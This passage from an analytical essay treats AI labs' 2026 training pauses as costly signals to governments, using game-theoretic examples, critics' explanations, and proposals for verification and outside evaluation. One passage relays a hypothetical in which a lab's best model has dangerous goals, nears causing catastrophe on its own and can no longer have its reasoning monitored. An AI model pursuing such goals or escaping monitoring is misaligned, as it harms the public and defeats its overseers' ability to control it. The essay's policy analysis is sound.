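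Other labs did not pause in response that day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. If the pause was partly meant to get rivals to slow down too, it produced only statements at first.

### Other explanations for the pauses

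The marketing explanation fits the June call, which came with impressive product figures just before a share sale. It fits the summer halts poorly, since a company looking for publicity would not have kept them quiet for weeks. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture because of its warnings, and answers that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit".

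An accusation of regulatory capture is a claim about which rules a company wants, so Amodei's proposals are the best evidence on it. He asks for outside testing, government power to block dangerous training, and a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. These would bind Anthropic as tightly as its closest rivals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further passages in which Amodei says states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking easy rules for itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

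But rules that bind every leading developer equally can still help whoever is in front. The proposals are therefore evidence against the cruder charge that Anthropic wants burdens only for others, but not against the charge that it wants everyone to slow down while it leads.

A lab may also give up little by delaying if it is short of computing power. Without enough chips to both train a new model and serve its customers, it might have postponed the training anyway and then taken credit for caution. In that case, limits on customers' use should ease during the delay. A shortage of money is less plausible for a company that had just raised $81 billion, and a six-week delay mostly postpones spending rather than reducing it. Investors may still have welcomed any hint of restraint in spending, which would help explain the share price.

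Anthropic also faced outside pressure. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut, several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition had publicly declared that it was not a safe AI lab. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the six weeks would end around when a new Congress took office, and Johnson reports that the House Democratic leader had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. All of this raises the private reward *g* from looking careful, which a company would get whatever its evidence showed.

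Anthropic's defenders answer the opposite complaint, that a company this worried ought to stop altogether. A commenter on the same post imagined an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic alone stopped, the chance of disaster would then double from 20% to 40%, an *r* of 2 in the pause model. Amodei himself calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means this, an official can infer from continued training that the company has not reached that conclusion, but not whether it puts the risk at 1% or 25%.

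Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures outsiders can't see. This seems fair, but it makes a particular delay hard to interpret, because all three cases look much the same from outside.

Amodei's strategy creates a further difficulty, even if everyone acts in good faith. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. It also describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible behavior attracts recruits, and sometimes customers and good press, until rivals copy it. The better this works, the less a company loses by acting responsibly, and the more companies will do so regardless of what they know. That would be good for safety, but a pause can signal private evidence only if companies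 without that evidence would not copy it. If pausing becomes an industry standard, governments will no longer be able to tell from a pause which company has seen something alarming.

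## What would have to accompany a pause for it to be believed

The real pauses of 2026 were short and probably cost little. Ruby's *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* (2026), a fictional news report that appeared on April Fools' Day, imagines a longer and more expensive one. In it, Anthropic stops training new models, sets no date for resuming, and keeps selling the old ones. Trading in its shares freezes, and analysts guess that it has lost $150 billion to $250 billion in value. The company's one-sentence explanation is that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. Two anonymous insiders give different accounts of what went wrong, and the reporters can't confirm either.

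In the story, the sacrifice is persuasive anyway. Within two days, a bill to halt data center construction gains eight sponsors in Congress, and five governments call for emergency talks. The narrator argues that nobody can now dismiss the fear of AI without explaining why a company would do something so expensive. A skeptic's explanation is that Anthropic will lobby for slow, burdensome rules and keep its lead while its rivals struggle to comply.

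A loss of $200 billion makes it hard to believe that a pause is a publicity stunt. But in a comment under the story, the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that if this happened, he would think Anthropic was being irrational. Suppose that 30% of companies with alarming evidence would pause at such a loss, and so would 5% of those with reassuring evidence, because their leaders fear AI whatever the tests show. An observer who had put the chance of alarming evidence at 10% would then raise it to 40% after seeing a pause. If doubling the loss halved both the 30% and the 5%, the observer would still arrive at 40%.

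Another commenter thought a real pause at Anthropic would follow some specific discovery that would scare other specialists too. This commenter argued that the announcement has failed if reporters are left asking why the company stopped. OpenAI's board made that mistake in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" and produced no proof. Ruby replied that the story was only meant to challenge the claim that a lone pause would achieve nothing, and conceded that governments would react more slowly.

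Kwa sketched a more convincing sequence. In it, Anthropic finds that its best model has dangerous goals and is close to being able to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that the company can no longer monitor the model's reasoning. Staff spend weeks trying to fix these problems and fail, while the company loses perhaps $2 billion in value a day. Anthropic learns privately that other labs have seen similar problems. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR review the evidence, and Anthropic presents it to its rivals. Outside groups publish statements at the same time. Amodei then brings a draft policy to Congress and testifies beside someone from the institute, ideally with Altman there too.

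The company loses a great deal of money in this version too, but the loss adds little to its credibility. A company with reassuring evidence could also give up revenue, but it would struggle to produce a dangerous model, a record of failed repairs and reviewers who agreed with it.

### Stopping for good or stopping on trial

In the autumn, the blogger Scott Alexander argued against companies pausing alone in an essay called *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes Alexander's definition, under which a company worried about AI must stop even if it expects its rivals to continue, and its worried employees should quit. Alexander would prefer a pause that everyone agrees to or, failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies. If neither happens, he wants those companies to stay in the race.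 In a later reply, which appears in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he compares stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering because war is evil.

Officials would learn little about danger if a company that followed the view Alexander attacks stopped training, because it would stop on principle, whatever its latest tests showed, like the cautious companies in the pause model. They would learn just as little if a company that followed his own plan kept training, because it would do so even if its evidence was frightening.

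Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that outsiders may wonder if this is "some kind of death cult" when they hear that developers sincerely expect AI to threaten the world within three years and are building it at full speed. He also thinks the careful case for racing amounts to the same thing as the crude nationalist one, since both sides say they are the good guys and should get there first. If so, the two kinds of developer are in a pooling equilibrium.

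He uses a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing to argue against him. Logical argument is an *asymmetric weapon* because it works better for people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for anyone. This asymmetry is close to the single-crossing condition. A lead in AI is useful to careless developers as well as careful ones, so building a lead doesn't show whether a company is careful.

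Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that it matters to plan for what to do without one, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable versions of stopping and raising the alarm to do more good than harm even if there is no global pause.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading lab stops its capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products. The lab defines the halt to suit its own teams and resumes if nobody follows. Lifland similarly proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to "signal seriousness to China". Development would resume, slowly, only if talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race.

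Is a pause that the company can call off a weaker signal because it costs less? The pause model suggests that this depends on how likely rivals are to follow. Take an easily replaced company that expects a loss *d* of 20 if its evidence is alarming (H) and 2 if it is reassuring (L). A lasting pause costs 10. A trial pause costs 2 if the company gives up and resumes, and the full 10 if its rivals follow and it stays stopped. Either announcement brings 3 in goodwill. If rivals follow, nobody causes the harm, while a failed trial prevents none of it. With *s* for the chance that rivals follow, a trial pause is worth

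3 + *s*(*d* − 10) − 2(1 − *s*)

| Chance that rivals follow | Lasting pause: value to H, to L | Who makes it | Trial pause: value to H, to L | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.2, −6.6 | nobody | 2.2, 0.4 | both |
| 30% | 0.4, −6.3 | only H | 4.6, −0.8 | only H |
| 60% | 5.8, −5.7 | only H | 8.2, −2.6 | only H |

When rivals will almost certainly refuse, a trial pause brings publicity at little sacrifice, so L companies use it too. They stop once the chance of agreement passes 17%, because they might have to go through with a long pause they don't want. An H company will risk a lasting pause only if the chance is at least 28%. Between 17% and 28%, only the trial pause distinguishes H companies from L companies. Above 28%, both kinds of pause do, and an H company gives up less with the trial.

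This result holds only if the company stays stopped once its rivals agree. An L company that could quietly resume after they had stopped would gain a lead while giving up almost nothing. The result also fails for a front-runner that would lose nothing in a joint pause because it would keep its lead. Such a company would gain from a trial pause however small the chance of agreement, even if its evidence was reassuring. A trial pause shows that the sender wants its rivals to stop, but a leader may want that for its own reasons.

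The trial may also cost more than it seems. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter". Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. Both are discussing a general halt, but a single company also faces the question of how hard it would be to restart. If restarting were hard enough to raise the cost of a failed trial from 2 to 3, an L company would no longer copy it even at a 10% chance of agreement, while an H company would still go ahead. The trial becomes more credible as restarting gets harder, until no company is willing to try it.

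A company could instead promise to stop if its rivals do. Irving argues that such a promise isn't simply easier to get than a pause, because it commits the company to acting on ambiguous evidence about the strategic situation, which companies rarely do. The promise is also a weaker signal, since the company gives up nothing unless rivals agree. In the example, an L company would make it whenever the chance of agreement was below 37.5%. A trial pause still leaves some ambiguity, because at the end someone has to decide whether a rival that halted for a month, or halved its training, counts as having followed.

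### Showing the evidence to outsiders

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to judge how risky it is. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. A pause shows that a company can hold back, but officials deciding whether to stop everyone else also need a risk assessment they can trust.

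In the pause model, even a sincere company could be wrong about the danger, and a second company's separate test made the evidence much stronger. A separate test by independent evaluators would help in the same way. Evaluators who only reread the company's results could rule out faked results but not mistaken ones.

Good evidence of danger may itself be dangerous to publish. The commenter who wanted proof admitted that it would be tricky to publish any without helping other developers "turn the dial up" on whatever had scared Anthropic. Kwa's imaginary model finds an endless list of flaws in the company's own software, and a convincing report on them would help attackers. Confidential review avoids this problem, as it did when governments learned about the weaknesses in cryptography. But the public then has to trust the reviewers, who are also senders with their own interests.

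How much a statement of support adds to a pause's credibility depends on who makes it. Kwa's plan includes one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of whose members wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The institute would presumably support almost any pause, so its support would add little. An evaluator that had often judged models safe enough to release would be much more persuasive.

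### A halt that others can check

A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from earlier in the debate, wrote that a unilateral pause is "not credible without assurances". Reputation provides some assurance. One reader of StanislavKrym's post did not expect Amodei to fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for a very minor gain. The same reader made an exception for the last few months before superintelligence, when a lead might be worth more than anyone's trust. In that case, reputation would fail when officials most needed to rely on it.

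A pause is hard to verify. Irving's company defines its own pause, which makes stopping easier but leaves outsiders unsure what has stopped. Outsiders also need to know what the company would have done otherwise, which was hard to establish for Anthropic's November delay. Evaluators would have to see the training schedule before the company announced the pause. Companies might reasonably fear that rivals would obtain the schedule, and a company could file an ambitious one just so that it could cancel it later.

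Keeping products on sale makes a pause harder to verify, because the data centers stay busy and inspectors have to tell training apart from ordinary use. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), even the supporter of a pause concedes that China might agree to one and then secretly cheat. Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could allow more cooperation by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. Verification can establish that a company has stopped, but establishing why it stopped requires other evidence.

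### Terms for starting again

Freese (2026) writes in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns* that "a brake controlled entirely by the person accelerating is not much of a brake." A company could let an outside evaluator decide when it may resume, under conditions it announces when it stops. The length of the pause would then be informative. Suppose companies of both types announce a pause, so the chance of alarming evidence is still 10%. If 90% of the L companies but only 10% of the H companies pass the evaluator's test within a month, a company that is still paused after a month has alarming evidence with probability 50%.

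A fixed date works less well, because an L company then knows exactly how much it will lose by copying the pause. Precise terms can also be too weak to matter. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is far too short. He assumes six further generations of models, so the waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

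The conditions may also be hard to write. Anthropic found its own capability levels ambiguous, and a company that can't pass a test has a strong reason to dispute it or rewrite the policy. Lifland's condition, that China's leaders seem determined to race, leaves the decision to whoever judges their intentions. If a company resumes because its rivals didn't follow, it has to say so plainly. Otherwise the public may take the restart as a sign that the danger has passed.

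### Turning down the rewards

A company can also make a pause more convincing by giving up some of the rewards an L company would pause for. One is public favor. In an October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Another is the chance to freeze a lead, which a front-runner could give up by sharing its safety methods or by agreeing to pause longer than its rivals.

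Giving up too much would defeat the purpose. In the pause model, an easily replaced company's private reward had to fall between 8 and 9.8 to be large enough to make H companies pause but too small to tempt L companies. No official could measure the reward accurately enough to keep it within so narrow a range.

There is also a practical objection to pausing. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by an AI company, Decker (2026) argues that developers need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Kwa likewise expected that in Ruby's story, where Anthropic pauses, the company's safety research would collapse because it could not pay for computing. Ruby was less sure, since research on existing models may need far less computing than a big training run, but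 guessed that the company's products would stay competitive for 6 to 12 months at most.

### Confirmation from rivals

A rival that wants to keep training has little reason to admit that it has seen the same danger. Suppose it would admit this 30% of the time if the danger were real, and 2% of the time if it were not. If officials initially put the probability of danger at 40%, an admission would raise their estimate to 91%, while silence would lower it only to 32%. Officials could therefore learn a lot from an admission, but silence shouldn't reassure them much. An admission would be less convincing from a rival that expected to benefit from a joint slowdown.

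Employees who resign are another possible source of evidence. Mowshowitz thinks quitting a major lab and raising the alarm obviously works, and people who do so often give up valuable shares. But a resignation may reflect an employee's values more than anything the company has found, and Alexander worries that the labs will lose careful people they need.

Kwa's plan relied on back channels to find out what other labs had seen. A commenter suggested a more dependable method, in which each chief executive would have a private button. Pressing it would mean "I am not worried enough to pause alone, but I would discuss a joint pause." The system would put executives in touch only if at least two had pressed it, so nobody would have to reveal their worries to rivals who didn't share them.

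An executive gives up almost nothing by pressing the button as described, so one with no worries might press it to find out who was losing confidence. The executives could require anyone who pressed it to deposit their evidence with an evaluator, who would check it before making the introduction. That would deter executives who were only curious, but it might also deter a worried one who had no solid evidence. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) writes that restraint between governments is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too, and executives who met would still face that problem. Wagman proposes that both sides agree in advance on warning signs and enforceable brakes.
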